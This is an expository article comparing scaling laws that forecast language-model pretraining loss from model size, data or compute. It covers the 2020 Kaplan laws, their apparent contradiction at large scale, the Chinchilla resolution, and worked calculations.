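# Forecasting the loss of very large language models: training compute versus model size and data

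## Loss, model size, data and compute: the laws being compared

A neural scaling law is an equation, fitted to a set of training runs, that relates how well a language model predicts text to the resources used to train it. Developers use these laws mainly to forecast the results of very large training runs, which cost too much to try several ways. A developer trains many small models, fits a curve to their results, and uses the curve to predict how well a run thousands of times larger will do. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same practice, in which developers make the forecast before committing the compute.

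A forecaster must first choose whether to predict loss from model size, from model size and the amount of training text, or from total training compute. Fits of all three kinds can use the same small runs and still predict different losses for the large run.

### Loss and its inputs

The vertical axis shows the loss. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, measured on text it did not see in training. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in eight would have a loss of ln 8, or about 2.08 nats per token; at one in six, the loss would be about 1.79. Some authors instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss (8 and 6 in these examples).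 *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) treats the two as equivalent. Both measures depend on the test text and on the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, so losses from different laboratories can rarely be compared directly.

Loss concerns only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, though researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be when pretraining ends.

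Model size, N, is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. D is the number of tokens in the training run. Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that the training takes, and it follows from the other two. Nearly all the arithmetic in a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, is matrix multiplication, where each parameter multiplies an incoming number and the result goes into a running sum. That makes two operations per parameter for each token in the forward pass, when the model computes its prediction. The backward pass, which works out how to change the parameters, costs about twice as much: it has to carry the error signal back through each layer and also compute a gradient for every parameter, and each job takes another multiplication and addition. Two operations forward and four backward make six per parameter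 per token, so over the whole run

C ≈ 6ND.

A model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens therefore needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates compute the same way but reports it in petaflop-days (PF-days). One PF-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so this model needs roughly 1.4 PF-days.

The formula holds for dense models, which use every parameter for every token. It omits the part of attention's compute that grows with context length, the amount of text the model processes at once. That part is small as long as the model's internal width is well above a twelfth of the context length, as it was for most models in the 2020 study, which used contexts of 1,024 tokens.

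Papers differ on what N should include. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embeddings, the tables that turn tokens and their positions into vectors, because including them blurred the trend. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, tried six ways of counting on models of 4 to 34 million parameters and got a reasonable scaling law from each. They chose a count that makes C = 6ND exact. It includes attention and the output layer but omits the input embedding, because looking up a table entry takes no arithmetic.

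### Power laws and the floor under them

In a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by a fixed factor. If L = a/x^b, then log L = log a − b log x, so the data fall on a straight line of slope −b when both axes are logarithmic. Forecasters extend this line to predict the loss at larger x. The power b, called the scaling exponent, is small for language models. Kaplan and colleagues found an exponent of 0.076 for model size, which means that doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95.

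A pure power law heads for zero, and loss cannot get there, because text is not fully predictable. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, therefore added a constant:

L(x) = L∞ + (x₀/x)^α, where x is model size, compute or data.

The constant is called the irreducible loss (E from here on), and the shrinking remainder is called the reducible loss. In information theory, the irreducible loss estimates the entropy of the data, which is the uncertainty that remains even for a perfect predictor. The reducible loss estimates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) explains that the entropy depends only on the data, and that the divergence reaches zero only when the model's distribution matches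 the true one.

If loss has a floor, its plot against compute on logarithmic axes bends away from a straight line, at first so slightly that the bend is easy to miss. In an invented example, the true loss is 1.7 + 1.3/x^0.15, where x is compute relative to the smallest run, and the forecaster has runs at x = 1, 10 and 100. Their losses are 3.00, 2.62 and 2.35. The best straight line through them on logarithmic axes is within 0.024 nats of all three, which is about the variation between random seeds that Kaplan and colleagues estimated for their own runs (0.02). For a run with 1,000 times the compute of the largest of the three, the true loss is 1.93, but the line gives 1.62, which is below the floor of 1.7.

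Forecasts therefore depend heavily on the floor E, which small runs constrain poorly. If the floor is a property of the data, fits against model size and against compute should give the same value. Henighan and colleagues found close agreement for images at 32 × 32 pixels (2.20 and 2.21) but not for mathematics problems (0.28 and 0.14). They thought the mathematics gap might come from weight decay, a training setting that affects the compute fit. For language, they could not obtain a meaningful estimate even with data from GPT-3, then their largest model, and they reported pure power laws, which have no floor. Some researchers still fit compute curves that way. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), for example, fits a straight line to the logarithms of loss and compute. This is sensible for comparing methods over a tested range, but riskier for extrapolating far beyond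 it.

### The three candidates

With a floor included, the size law is

L(N) = E + A/N^α.

This law has no data term, so it can only be right if data is plentiful enough not to limit the model, or if data varies with N in the same way in every run.

The size-and-data law adds a term:

L(N,D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

Lovelace and colleagues interpret E as the loss that no model could remove, A/N^α as the loss added when a model is too small to represent the patterns in the text, and B/D^β as the loss added by training on too little text. The form is often called the Chinchilla law, after the 2022 study that popularised it. It treats every training token as new, so it needs some correction for runs that pass over the same text several times.

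The compute law is

L(C) = E + k/C^γ.

L(C) is the lowest loss achievable with a given amount of compute. A model that reaches it, through a good division of compute between parameters and tokens, is compute-optimal. Finding points on this curve takes more work than for the others. One common method fixes a compute budget and trains models of several sizes on it, each with as many tokens as 6ND allows. The smallest models see many tokens but have too little capacity, the largest see too few tokens, and the loss reaches a minimum at a size in between. That minimum is one point on the compute curve, and repeating the process at other budgets gives more points. Another method plots loss against compute during training for models of many sizes and fits the lower edge of the combined curves. *Zero-Shot Performance Prediction for Probabilistic Scaling Laws* (2025) uses this second method for budgets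 between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ FLOP, and warns that the fitted law can change with the compute range and the set of curves used.

All three laws describe well-tuned models. A small model with a badly chosen learning rate has a loss above the true curve and will tilt any line fitted to data that includes it. Lourie and colleagues measured how much tuning an accurate law requires. They could not estimate a law when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each scale. With 64 they found a law, but it extrapolated weakly, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. Larger models were less sensitive to the settings, so the worst tuning errors tend to be at the low-compute end of the curve, where a small tilt causes the most error in a long extrapolation.

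### The constants of 2020

Much of the argument over which law to extend stems from three equations in Kaplan and colleagues' paper. They trained transformers of up to 1.5 billion parameters on as many as 23 billion tokens of web text, and fitted power laws with no floor on the loss. N, the number of parameters, excludes embeddings, and compute is measured in petaflop/s-days (PF-days).

| Law | Condition attached to it |
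|---|---|
| L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076 | Training to convergence on ample data |
| L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095 | A large model on limited data, with training stopped once test loss stops falling |
| L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050 | Ample data, the best model size for the compute, and sufficiently small batches |

The large constant in each formula is the input value at which the predicted loss would be exactly 1 nat. These constants depend on the tokenizer and, as the paper warns, have no fundamental meaning. The conditions under which each law holds matter more. "Convergence" means training until the loss has nearly stopped improving, which the paper advises against. By its analysis, compute-efficient training stops when the loss is still about 10% above the converged value, so a large compute-efficient run should end above the L(N) line. For a model with 100 billion parameters, the size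 law gives 1.67 nats, while such a run should end nearer 1.84.

In the third equation, C is an estimate of the minimum compute needed to reach each loss, not the compute the runs actually used. Kaplan and colleagues had trained most of their models with one fixed batch size (the number of tokens processed between updates to the parameters), which wastes compute, so they adjusted the figures. Without the adjustment, the exponent was 0.057 instead of 0.050. Over a thousandfold increase in compute, the unadjusted exponent cuts the loss by 33% and the adjusted one cuts it by 29%. They recommend the adjusted curve for predictions and expect it to give "a reliable extrapolation for larger compute". This recommendation covers only the choice between the two compute curves and does not compare compute with model size.

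### Two claims that often travel together

"Forecast from compute" can mean that compute predicts loss better than model size alone, or better than model size and training tokens together. People tend to argue for the first claim and then assume the second.

The first is fairly safe. The size law predicts the same loss for two planned models of 100 billion parameters, even if one will be trained on 300 billion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. The problem begins when the law is fitted. If all the small runs used the same number of tokens, the data term B/D^β was the same in each, and a curve in N alone will absorb it into the floor. The forecast for a larger run with more data will then be too high. Finnveden (2020), in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, ran into this problem with the eight models of the GPT-3 family, all trained on 300 billion tokens. By the scaling laws of the time, that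 was far more than the small models needed and barely enough for the largest. The small models therefore looked disproportionately good, and a trend against size would have understated what larger models could gain with suitable training.

Model size predicts loss as well as compute does when every run uses the same number of tokens per parameter. D is then proportional to N, and C to N², so the size law is equivalent to the compute law, with an exponent twice as large. A run with 10,000 times the compute has 100 times the parameters, and both laws forecast the same loss. In practice, L(N) is less reliable because developers change the ratio of tokens to parameters.

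The second claim is much harder to defend, because L(N,D) contains all the information in L(C) and more. A budget of 10²⁴ FLOP could train a model with 100 billion parameters on about 1.7 trillion tokens, or one with 10 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens. The compute law predicts the same loss for both, and that prediction is right only for a compute-optimal run. The size-and-data law gives a separate prediction for each. Forecasters can also derive a compute law from it by choosing the best N and D for each C. If the additive form were exactly right and its constants exactly known, the two laws would agree on every compute-optimal run, and L(C) would add no information.

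Forecasting from compute can therefore be more accurate only if the fitted L(N,D) is imperfect. L(N,D) has five constants to estimate, compared with three for L(C). Its additive form may also be wrong in a way that is hard to detect among small models, whereas a curve through the best runs at each compute budget needs no assumption about how size and data combine. However, fitting only the best runs discards the information in all the others. Finnveden thought the compute law was intuitively the better choice, but considered this "highly unclear" for larger models because the 2020 versions of the two laws contradict each other when extrapolated far enough. Finnveden based the projections on L(N,D) instead.

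## The contradiction between the 2020 scaling laws at large scale

Kaplan and colleagues identified the contradiction in section 6.3 of their paper. At large enough compute, their compute law, L(C), predicts a lower loss than their data law allows for the amount of text the run would use. Both laws fit the small runs well, so at least one must fail somewhere above the tested range. Anyone extending L(C) needs to know whether the planned run lies beyond that point.

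### How much text a compute budget buys

L(C) and L(D) have different inputs, so comparing them takes a rule for how many tokens go with each compute budget. Kaplan and colleagues got one from the best model size at each budget, which grew as C^0.73. Ten times the compute called for a model about five times larger. Since C ≈ 6ND, that left room for slightly less than twice as many tokens. The rule is D = 2C/6N, which comes to

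D ≈ 4 × 10¹⁰ × C^0.26

when C is in PF-days. The 2 is there because C is the minimum compute, which only very small batches achieve. Kaplan and colleagues assumed training at the critical batch size, a compromise between speed and economy that doubles it. They also assumed that the run never reuses a token. This makes D as large as it can be, because a run that processes 100 billion tokens cannot have learned from more than 100 billion different ones.

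According to an earlier part of the same paper, data had to grow much faster to limit overfitting, which occurs when a model learns quirks of its training text that do not carry over to new text. The number of tokens had to grow as N^0.74, which is equivalent to C^0.54 along the compute-optimal path. Compute-optimal training would therefore eventually lead to overfitting, even if the model saw each piece of text only once.

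The token rule lets us write the data law as a function of compute. L(D) falls as D^−0.095 and D grows as C^0.26, so the lowest loss the data allows falls as C^−0.025. The compute law falls as C^−0.050, which is twice as steep on a log-log plot. With the paper's rounded constants, the two laws compare as follows.

| Compute (PF-days) | Tokens, from the rule above | Loss from L(C) | Lowest loss for that many tokens, from L(D) |
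|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 billion | 2.66 | 1.98 |
| 100 | 130 billion | 2.11 | 1.77 |
| 10,000 | 440 billion | 1.68 | 1.58 |
| 1 million | 1.5 trillion | 1.33 | 1.41 |
| 100 million | 4.8 trillion | 1.06 | 1.26 |

Up to 10,000 PF-days, the compute law predicts a higher loss than the data bound, L(D). This is expected because L(D) is the loss of a large model trained for as many passes over its data as help, and a compute-efficient run stops well before that point. At a million PF-days, the compute law predicts a loss of 1.33 nats, which is below the bound. If the data law is right, no model of any size could reach that loss on the 1.5 trillion tokens the run would use.

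### Where the two laws cross

Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the two laws cross at about 10⁴ PF-days of compute, with 10¹² parameters, 10¹² tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats per token. The parameter count is more than 600 times that of their largest model. They called the figures highly uncertain and thought the true values could be ten times higher or lower.

Recomputing the crossing from the published constants gives a sense of how uncertain. Setting L(C) equal to L(D), with D from the rule above, gives

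C^0.0253 ≈ 2.66 / 1.98,

or C ≈ 1.1 × 10⁵ PF-days. That is about ten times the published value, and the loss there is 1.49 nats instead of 1.7. A summary table in the same paper has a slightly different token rule, 2 × 10¹⁰ × C^0.27. With that version the crossing falls at 1.1 × 10⁴ PF-days, 1.2 trillion parameters and 1.67 nats, close to the published figures except for the tokens, which come to 0.25 trillion. The published figures do not quite fit each other either. A model with 10¹² parameters trained on 10¹² tokens needs about 7 × 10⁴ PF-days, while a minimum compute of 10⁴ corresponds to 2 × 10⁴ at the critical batch size.

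The crossing moves so much because the two lines are nearly parallel. Their slopes differ by only 0.025, so a 1% error in the level of either line shifts the crossing by a factor of about 1.5. Doubling the constant in the token rule lowers the data bound by 6%, which moves the crossing about thirteenfold. The crossing is just as sensitive to the exponents. Changing the compute exponent from 0.050 to 0.048, with the loss at 1 PF-day held fixed, moves the crossing from 1.1 × 10⁵ to 2.9 × 10⁵ PF-days. The 2020 fits therefore gave good reason to expect a breakdown at some scale, but not a reliable estimate of that scale.

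### The conjecture about the entropy of language

The cautious reading is that the laws fail at or before the crossing. Kaplan and colleagues also made the bolder suggestion that, if models cannot usefully grow past 10¹² parameters without a different kind of data requirement, a model of that size may have already extracted all the reliable information in text. The loss at the crossing, 1.7 nats per token, would then be a rough estimate of the entropy of language. This is about 0.57 bits per character, since their text averaged 4.3 characters per token.

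One objection is that the loss curve must flatten as it nears the entropy of natural language, so the two straight lines might never cross. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* addresses this with a thought experiment. Suppose someone appends random tokens to every training example. No model can predict them, so the loss rises by a constant, and progress is better measured by the distance above that constant. The noise affects every trend equally, so the crossing stays at the same compute and model size, though at a higher loss. The crossing could therefore still be meaningful even if it occurs after the raw loss has begun to level off.

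Later estimates of the floor were near 1.7 nats per token or somewhat above it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) lists fits to several collections of web text, with values from 1.68 to 2.01. The resemblance only weakly supports the conjecture, because those fits used other datasets, whose floors may differ, and because the recomputed crossing ranges from 1.49 to 1.67 depending on which version of the token rule is used. The conjecture also depends on the crossing being real, which is the larger difficulty.

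### Learning curves and the data bound

Later in 2020, Henighan and colleagues examined the same conflict in models that generate small images, for which they could estimate the floor. The data and compute trends gave nearly the same floor (2,013 and 2,023 nats per image, respectively, at 16 × 16 pixels). The lines still crossed after they subtracted it to compare only the reducible losses, so a missing floor did not cause the conflict.

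When each model's loss during training is plotted against the number of tokens it has processed, every learning curve lies above L(D), the best loss that fully trained models reached with that much data. The gap exists because a model doesn't learn everything it could from the data in one pass. Larger models' curves lie closer to L(D). No curve can go below L(D), and a large enough model trained with a perfect optimizer would follow it exactly.

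The extended L(C) does go below it. Henighan and colleagues concluded that one of three trends had to break at the crossing or earlier, but could not say which: the data law, the compute law, or the rule for the best model size. Their plot also shows that the crossing moves a long way when the exponent in the model-size rule changes by 5% in either direction. For 16 × 16 images that exponent was 0.74, which leaves 0.26 for data. Raising or lowering 0.74 by 5% changes the data exponent to 0.22 or 0.30, about 14% either way.

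Their tentative explanation was that the compute law had been steep partly because larger models learn more efficiently from each token than small ones. This source of improvement would run out once a model learned nearly everything it could from its first pass through the data. The compute frontier would then bend to follow L(D), so extending the old compute law past the bend would forecast too low a loss.

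The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist explains the argument in more detail in *the scaling inconsistency*, comparing training to quarrying. A larger model is a better extractor, and more data is a bigger quarry. As long as the extractor wastes most of the stone, improving it is the most efficient way to get more, which is why the 2020 rule put most new compute into model size. But no extractor can get 110 units of stone out of a quarry that holds 100. The post also identifies an assumption that would fail, namely that compute-efficient training stops when the loss is still 10% above its converged value. A model that learns nearly everything in one pass will end that pass closer to its converged loss than that.

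According to nostalgebraist, GPT-3 had almost reached this stage, because the learning curve of the largest version ran close to L(D). The evidence was approximate, since Henighan and colleagues had taken L(D) from models trained on slightly different text with half the context length, and they allowed for an error of 2% in the loss. nostalgebraist therefore predicted that developers would start to use more of each additional unit of compute for data and less for model size, which they did. nostalgebraist also expected little further progress from text alone, because Common Crawl, the largest web collection used for GPT-3, supplied only 410 billion tokens. This was too pessimistic, because within two years DeepMind had trained a language model on 1.4 trillion tokens.

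### Finnveden's choice between the two laws

In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, Finnveden had to choose a scaling law to project the GPT-3 family to much larger compute budgets. L(C) predicts loss directly from compute. The 2020 form of L(N,D) gives the loss of a model trained to convergence on D tokens but doesn't specify how many passes that takes, so it doesn't determine the compute.

L(N, D) still implies a minimum amount of compute, because training to convergence on D tokens means processing each of them at least once, which takes about 6ND FLOP. For any target loss, Finnveden found the N and D that reach it with the smallest product and treated the resulting 6ND as a lower bound on compute. At small scales, L(C) is consistent with this bound because it predicts that reaching the same loss takes more compute. The two amounts are equal at around a trillion parameters, and for larger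 models L(C) predicts less compute than the minimum.

Finnveden explained this in the same way as Henighan and colleagues. Larger models need fewer passes over their data to converge, and L(C) reflects that trend because it comes from runs in which the trend held. L(N,D) always describes models trained to convergence, so the trend does not affect it. The trend has to stop at one pass, because no model can learn from its data in less than that. Beyond that point, L(N,D) should give the better forecast, with a single pass taking 6ND operations. Finnveden assumed this for every model beyond about 10¹² parameters.

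This choice made training data grow much faster with compute in Finnveden's projections than under the compute-optimal rule they replaced. Minimising 6ND under the 2020 form of L(N,D) makes tokens grow as N^0.74, and hence as about C^0.43, rather than as C^0.27.

The projections could still understate the compute if models took longer than expected to reach the single-pass stage. Finnveden thought the error was unlikely to exceed a factor of six, because GPT-3 had used about six times the minimum compute that L(N,D) gave for its loss, and larger models should come closer to the minimum. With the 2020 compute exponent, a factor of six in compute corresponds to a considerable difference in loss, about 9%, or 0.15 nats at a loss of 1.7. The choice of constants added more uncertainty. Kaplan and colleagues had published two sets for L(N,D), derived in slightly different ways, and switching from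 one to the other raised Finnveden's compute estimates by a factor of two to five.

### How the contradiction dissolved

The main error was in the rule for the best model size. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) trained more than 400 models, matching the learning-rate schedule to the length of each run. They found that the best number of tokens grows as C^0.50 to C^0.54, depending on the estimation method. They tested this result with Chinchilla, a model of 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its training used about 6,800 PF-days, slightly less compute than the published crossover point, but more tokens than that point.

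The faster growth in data almost removes the conflict, even if both 2020 loss laws are unchanged. If tokens grow as C^0.5, the data bound falls as C^−0.0475, nearly as fast as the compute law. If the token rule also matches Chinchilla's compute budget and token count, the lines do not meet until beyond 10³⁶ PF-days. Both laws would by then predict a loss of about 0.04 nats, and they would have become useless long before, because neither has a floor on the loss. If tokens grow as C^0.54, the data bound falls slightly faster than the compute law, and the lines never cross at larger compute.

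In the additive law that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, E + A/N^α + B/D^β, no crossing is possible at all. An infinitely large model trained on D tokens has a loss of E + B/D^β. Any real model has the term A/N^α on top of that and so stays above it. The margin along the compute-optimal path follows from the condition for the best split of a budget, which is that moving a little compute from parameters to tokens, or back, no longer lowers the loss:

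αA/N^α = βB/D^β.

With their fitted exponents, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the size term of a compute-optimal model is always 82% as large as the data term. Its reducible loss is therefore about 1.8 times that of an infinitely large model trained on the same data, at every compute budget. The data term describes a single pass over the text, while the 2020 L(D) allowed several, so the two bounds are not quite the same. With optimal training, the bound for repeated passes would be no higher than the bound for a single pass.

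*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* assumes the Chinchilla law is true and calculates how much compute a developer would waste by following the 2020 token rule. Its formula gives a factor of about 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.4 at 10²², 18 at 10²⁴ and 130 at 10²⁶. Over the same range, the data term grows from two thirds of the reducible loss to 96% of it. In this calculation, the loss curve does bend to follow the data bound, as Henighan and colleagues proposed, but only for runs that keep enlarging the model without adding enough text, and a good split of compute between the two avoids the bend.

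Zou, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Frontiers*, defend the older exponents. In their theory, a model learns the patterns in its data in order of frequency, and its reducible loss is roughly the largest of three terms, set by model size, data and optimization. The 2020 and 2022 rules then both solve the same problem correctly, but for different limiting resources. The theory correctly rules out a loss below the data bound. It fits less well with a comparison by Hoffmann and colleagues at 10²¹ FLOP (about 12 PF-days), in which a model sized by their rule clearly outperformed one sized by the 2020 rule. That budget is within reach of the 2020 experiments and about a thousandth of the published crossover, so the 2020 rule already produced poor model sizes far below the compute at which the two laws cross.

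Even with the token rule fixed, the 2020 compute law still has no floor on loss. A 2022 post, *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes*, plots it against the compute law implied by the Chinchilla fit. The two laws differ by less than 0.05 nats at 10²⁰ and 10²² FLOP, but the older law predicts a loss 0.25 nats lower at 10²⁴ FLOP and 0.48 nats lower at 10²⁶. The exact gaps are unreliable because the studies used different text, but the laws clearly diverge when extrapolated, despite nearly agreeing over the tested range.

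Without a crossing, there is no special loss to interpret, so the entropy conjecture lost its basis too. Training runs have also gone far past the compute budget at which the laws were supposed to fail. In December 2026 Our World in Data, using estimates by the research nonprofit Epoch AI, put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, or 1.1 × 10⁷ PF-days. That is roughly a thousand times the published crossover and a hundred times the higher recomputed one. The figure is an estimate and, by the definition in Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, includes fine-tuning after pretraining, but neither the uncertainty nor the fine-tuning could account for a difference that large. For the same budget, the 2020 token rule gives only about 2.7 trillion tokens. The 2020 compute law predicts a loss of 1.18 nats, but the data law implies that no model trained on that many tokens could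 get below 1.33.

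## Mathematical reasons for and against forecasting from compute

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the additive law L(N,D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, from which a few lines of calculus give a law relating loss to compute. The same calculus shows which errors in the constants damage a forecast and which hardly matter.

### Extracting the compute law

Suppose a developer has C operations to spend. Since C = 6ND, choosing the model size N also settles the number of tokens, D = C/6N, and the reducible loss depends on N alone:

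A/N^α + B(6N/C)^β.

The size term falls as the model grows. The data term rises, because every added parameter takes tokens away. At the lowest point the derivative with respect to N is zero:

−αA/N^(α+1) + βB(6/C)^β N^(β−1) = 0.

Multiplying through by N and putting D back in gives the balance condition used earlier,

αA/N^α = βB/D^β.

Hoffmann and colleagues solve this condition for the best size and token count:

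N = G(C/6)^a and D = (1/G)(C/6)^(1−a),

where a = β/(α+β) and G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)). With N growing as C^(β/(α+β)), the size term A/N^α falls as C to the power −αβ/(α+β). The data term falls at the same rate, so the two add up to a single power law:

L(C) = E + k/C^γ, with γ = αβ/(α+β).

Lourie and colleagues state the same exponent, which is easier to interpret in its reciprocal form, 1/γ = 1/α + 1/β. Halving the reducible loss means halving both terms, which takes 2^(1/α) times the parameters and 2^(1/β) times the tokens, so compute has to grow by the product of these two factors.

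Hoffmann and colleagues' constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. A later reanalysis corrected them, but they serve well enough for worked examples. They give

L(C) ≈ 1.69 + 1,071/C^0.1535,

with C in FLOP. Halving the reducible loss takes 7.7 times the parameters and 11.9 times the tokens, or about 91 times the compute.

### GPT-3 as a worked example

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. For a run with those numbers, the size term is 0.06 nats and the data term is 0.25, which brings the loss to about 2.00. This is the law's value for such a run on Hoffmann and colleagues' text, not the loss OpenAI measured on its own text. The table compares it with other ways of allocating compute, using the same constants.

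| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (GPT-3 = 1) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1 | 2.00 |
| Same loss, least compute | 15 billion | 1.2 trillion | 0.34 | 2.00 |
| Same compute, best division | 25 billion | 2.1 trillion | 1 | 1.95 |
| Ten times the parameters, same tokens | 1.75 trillion | 300 billion | 10 | 1.97 |
| Ten times the compute, best division | 69 billion | 7.6 trillion | 10 | 1.88 |

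With the best split between model size and data, a third of GPT-3's compute would have been enough to reach its loss. Making the model ten times larger without adding text takes ten times as much compute and still gives a higher loss than GPT-3's original compute could have reached with the best split. Even an infinitely large model could not get below a loss of 1.94 on those 300 billion tokens. The best sizes in the table use more than 80 tokens per parameter, whereas the other two methods in the same 2022 paper suggest closer to 20. This disagreement affects the losses much less than the sizes.

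Finnveden argues in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* that a size trend through the eight GPT-3 models has too shallow a slope and too high an intercept, because all eight were trained on the same number of tokens. The example also illustrates the size of this effect. Under the constants above, going from 175 billion to 1.75 trillion parameters on fixed data lowers the reducible loss by 11%. Increasing the data to match lowers it by 54%, but takes 164 times the compute of the smaller model.

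Plotting those eight losses against compute instead of size would not have helped. D is the same for every model, so compute is proportional to size and the curve has the same shape. The 2022 constants imply that 300 billion tokens suit a model of about 5 billion parameters. The family's curve touches the compute-optimal curve, L(C), near that size and lies above it on both sides, because only runs that divide compute sensibly between size and data follow L(C).

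### Reasons to expect better forecasts from compute

Having fewer constants to estimate is only a weak reason to forecast from compute. L(C) has three constants and L(N,D) has five, and when runs are few or noisy, each extra constant makes it easier to fit the noise. But a developer who forecasts from compute must still decide how large to make the model, which requires the constants a and G from the best-size rule and brings the total back to five. If the additive form holds, these are the five constants of L(N,D) in another form, because α = γ/a and β = γ/(1−a). When Lourie and colleagues removed one constant from L(N,D) by forcing α and β to be equal, predictions improved slightly for their largest models and worsened for the mid-sized ones.

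What the rearrangement does achieve is to separate the constants that matter for the loss from the ones that barely do. An error in dividing the compute moves the two terms in opposite directions, and near the best division the changes almost cancel. If a model is too large or too small by a factor m, with the tokens adjusted to keep compute fixed, then expanding the law around its minimum gives

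reducible loss ≈ (lowest reducible loss) × [1 + (αβ/2)(ln m)²].

The expansion has no linear term in ln m because the slope at a minimum is zero, and the coefficient of the squared term, αβ/2, is only 0.048. A model twice or half the optimal size therefore has a reducible loss about 2.3% above the minimum. At GPT-3's compute budget, that is 0.006 nats, well under the variation between random seeds in the 2020 experiments. The increase is between 9% and 10% for a factor of four and more than 25% for a factor of ten. By these constants, GPT-3 was about seven times too large, which raised its reducible loss by 18%.

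Kaplan and colleagues reached a similar result from their own equations, which have different exponents. Models between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needed at most 20% more compute to reach the same loss. The 2022 constants give 17% more compute for a model 2.2 times the best size.

*A Large Scale Investigation of Scaling Limits in Chemical Language Models* (2025) found that the compute-optimal model size grows as C^0.69 for budgets from 3 × 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Training every model on 20 tokens per parameter makes size grow as C^0.5 instead. By the 6ND formula, that rule picks a 5-million-parameter model at the lowest budget, where the optimum was about 2.5 million, and one of about 290 million at the highest, where the optimum was about 700 million. Although these sizes are off by a factor of two or more, the rule's loss stayed within 1% of the best fitted loss over the whole range.

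A steady misallocation does even less harm to a forecast. If every model is three times too large for its compute budget, each term changes by a factor that is the same at every budget. The reducible loss is then a constant multiple of its minimum and γ is unchanged, so a compute law fitted to such runs correctly forecasts a larger run that is also three times too large. The forecast becomes less accurate when the misallocation changes with scale. An error of 0.05 in the allocation exponent makes the model 1.6 times too large or too small after four more orders of magnitude of compute, which raises the reducible loss by about 1%. An error of 0.23, roughly the gap between the 2020 and 2022 rules, makes the model 8 times too large or too small and raises the reducible loss by about 20%.

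L(C) is fitted to runs from the same path that the large run will follow, whereas L(N,D) must also fit small models trained on a lot of text and large models trained on very little. If the additive form is wrong in those extremes, the error affects all five constants. Hoffmann and colleagues saw signs of this when their additive law fitted runs of up to 10²¹ FLOP less well than larger ones. Their fitting method gives outliers less weight, so it largely discounted the smaller runs. They attribute the smaller optimal model sizes that this fit recommends at large compute budgets to the same misfit.

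Paquette, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *4+3 Phases of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws*, give a case that can be solved exactly and in which the additive form fails. They study a linear model that receives its input only through a random projection, whose width is the model size, and train it with one pass of stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Its loss has four terms: one for training steps, one for model size, a cross term that depends on both, and one for the noise that random sampling adds to each update. If the input features shrink with their rank j as j^−0.7 and their weights in the target as j^−1.2, keeping only the step and size terms, as the additive law does, would give a compute exponent of 0.82. The correct exponent is 0.64, because the cross term and the noise determine the best trade-off between model size and training steps.

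Loss can be fitted along the compute-optimal path without knowing these terms. In a nearby case, with both powers at 0.7, Paquette and colleagues trained models of several sizes at fixed budgets, took the best at each budget, and measured an exponent of 0.648, compared with a theoretical value of 0.643. Their model is linear and minimises squared error, so the numbers do not apply to transformers. But the result shows that the best runs can follow a clean power law in compute even when the full dependence of loss on size and data is not a sum of two power laws.

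### What the compute law gives up

If the additive form is right, L(N,D) implies L(C). Kaplan and colleagues checked a similar implication on their own data. They minimised their law for model size and training steps at fixed compute, and predicted a compute exponent of 0.054 (0.052 in the paper's appendix). The direct fit gave 0.050. The two agree well over the range they tested, but a gap of 0.004 in the exponent changes the predicted loss by nearly 4% after four more orders of magnitude of compute.

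The direct fit also uses far fewer of the training runs. Hoffmann and colleagues compared model sizes at nine fixed compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. A compute law would therefore have nine points for its three constants, while the size-and-data law can use all of the more than 400 runs. Runs near the compute-optimal path isolate neither the size term nor the data term, but some of the discarded runs do. For example, when a small model is trained for far too long, the data term almost vanishes, so the loss can be used to estimate the size term.

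Each of those nine points is an estimate, the lowest point of a fitted parabola, and the fit works only if the sizes tried include some on both sides of the minimum. Meeting this condition takes the most compute at the largest budget, which matters most for extrapolation. Because the parabola is flat near its minimum, misallocating compute between model size and data adds little loss, but the best size is hard to estimate. The lowest loss is easier to estimate.

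Errors in locating the frontier can also fail to show in the curve. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) corrected several faults in a replication of the 2020 experiments. A long learning-rate warm-up and a large batch size had made the best losses too high, while omitting the output layer from the compute count had understated the compute used. These two effects nearly cancelled, perhaps by coincidence, so the compute-loss curve with all the faults present almost overlapped the fully corrected one. The compute law was right in that case even though the recommended model sizes were wrong.

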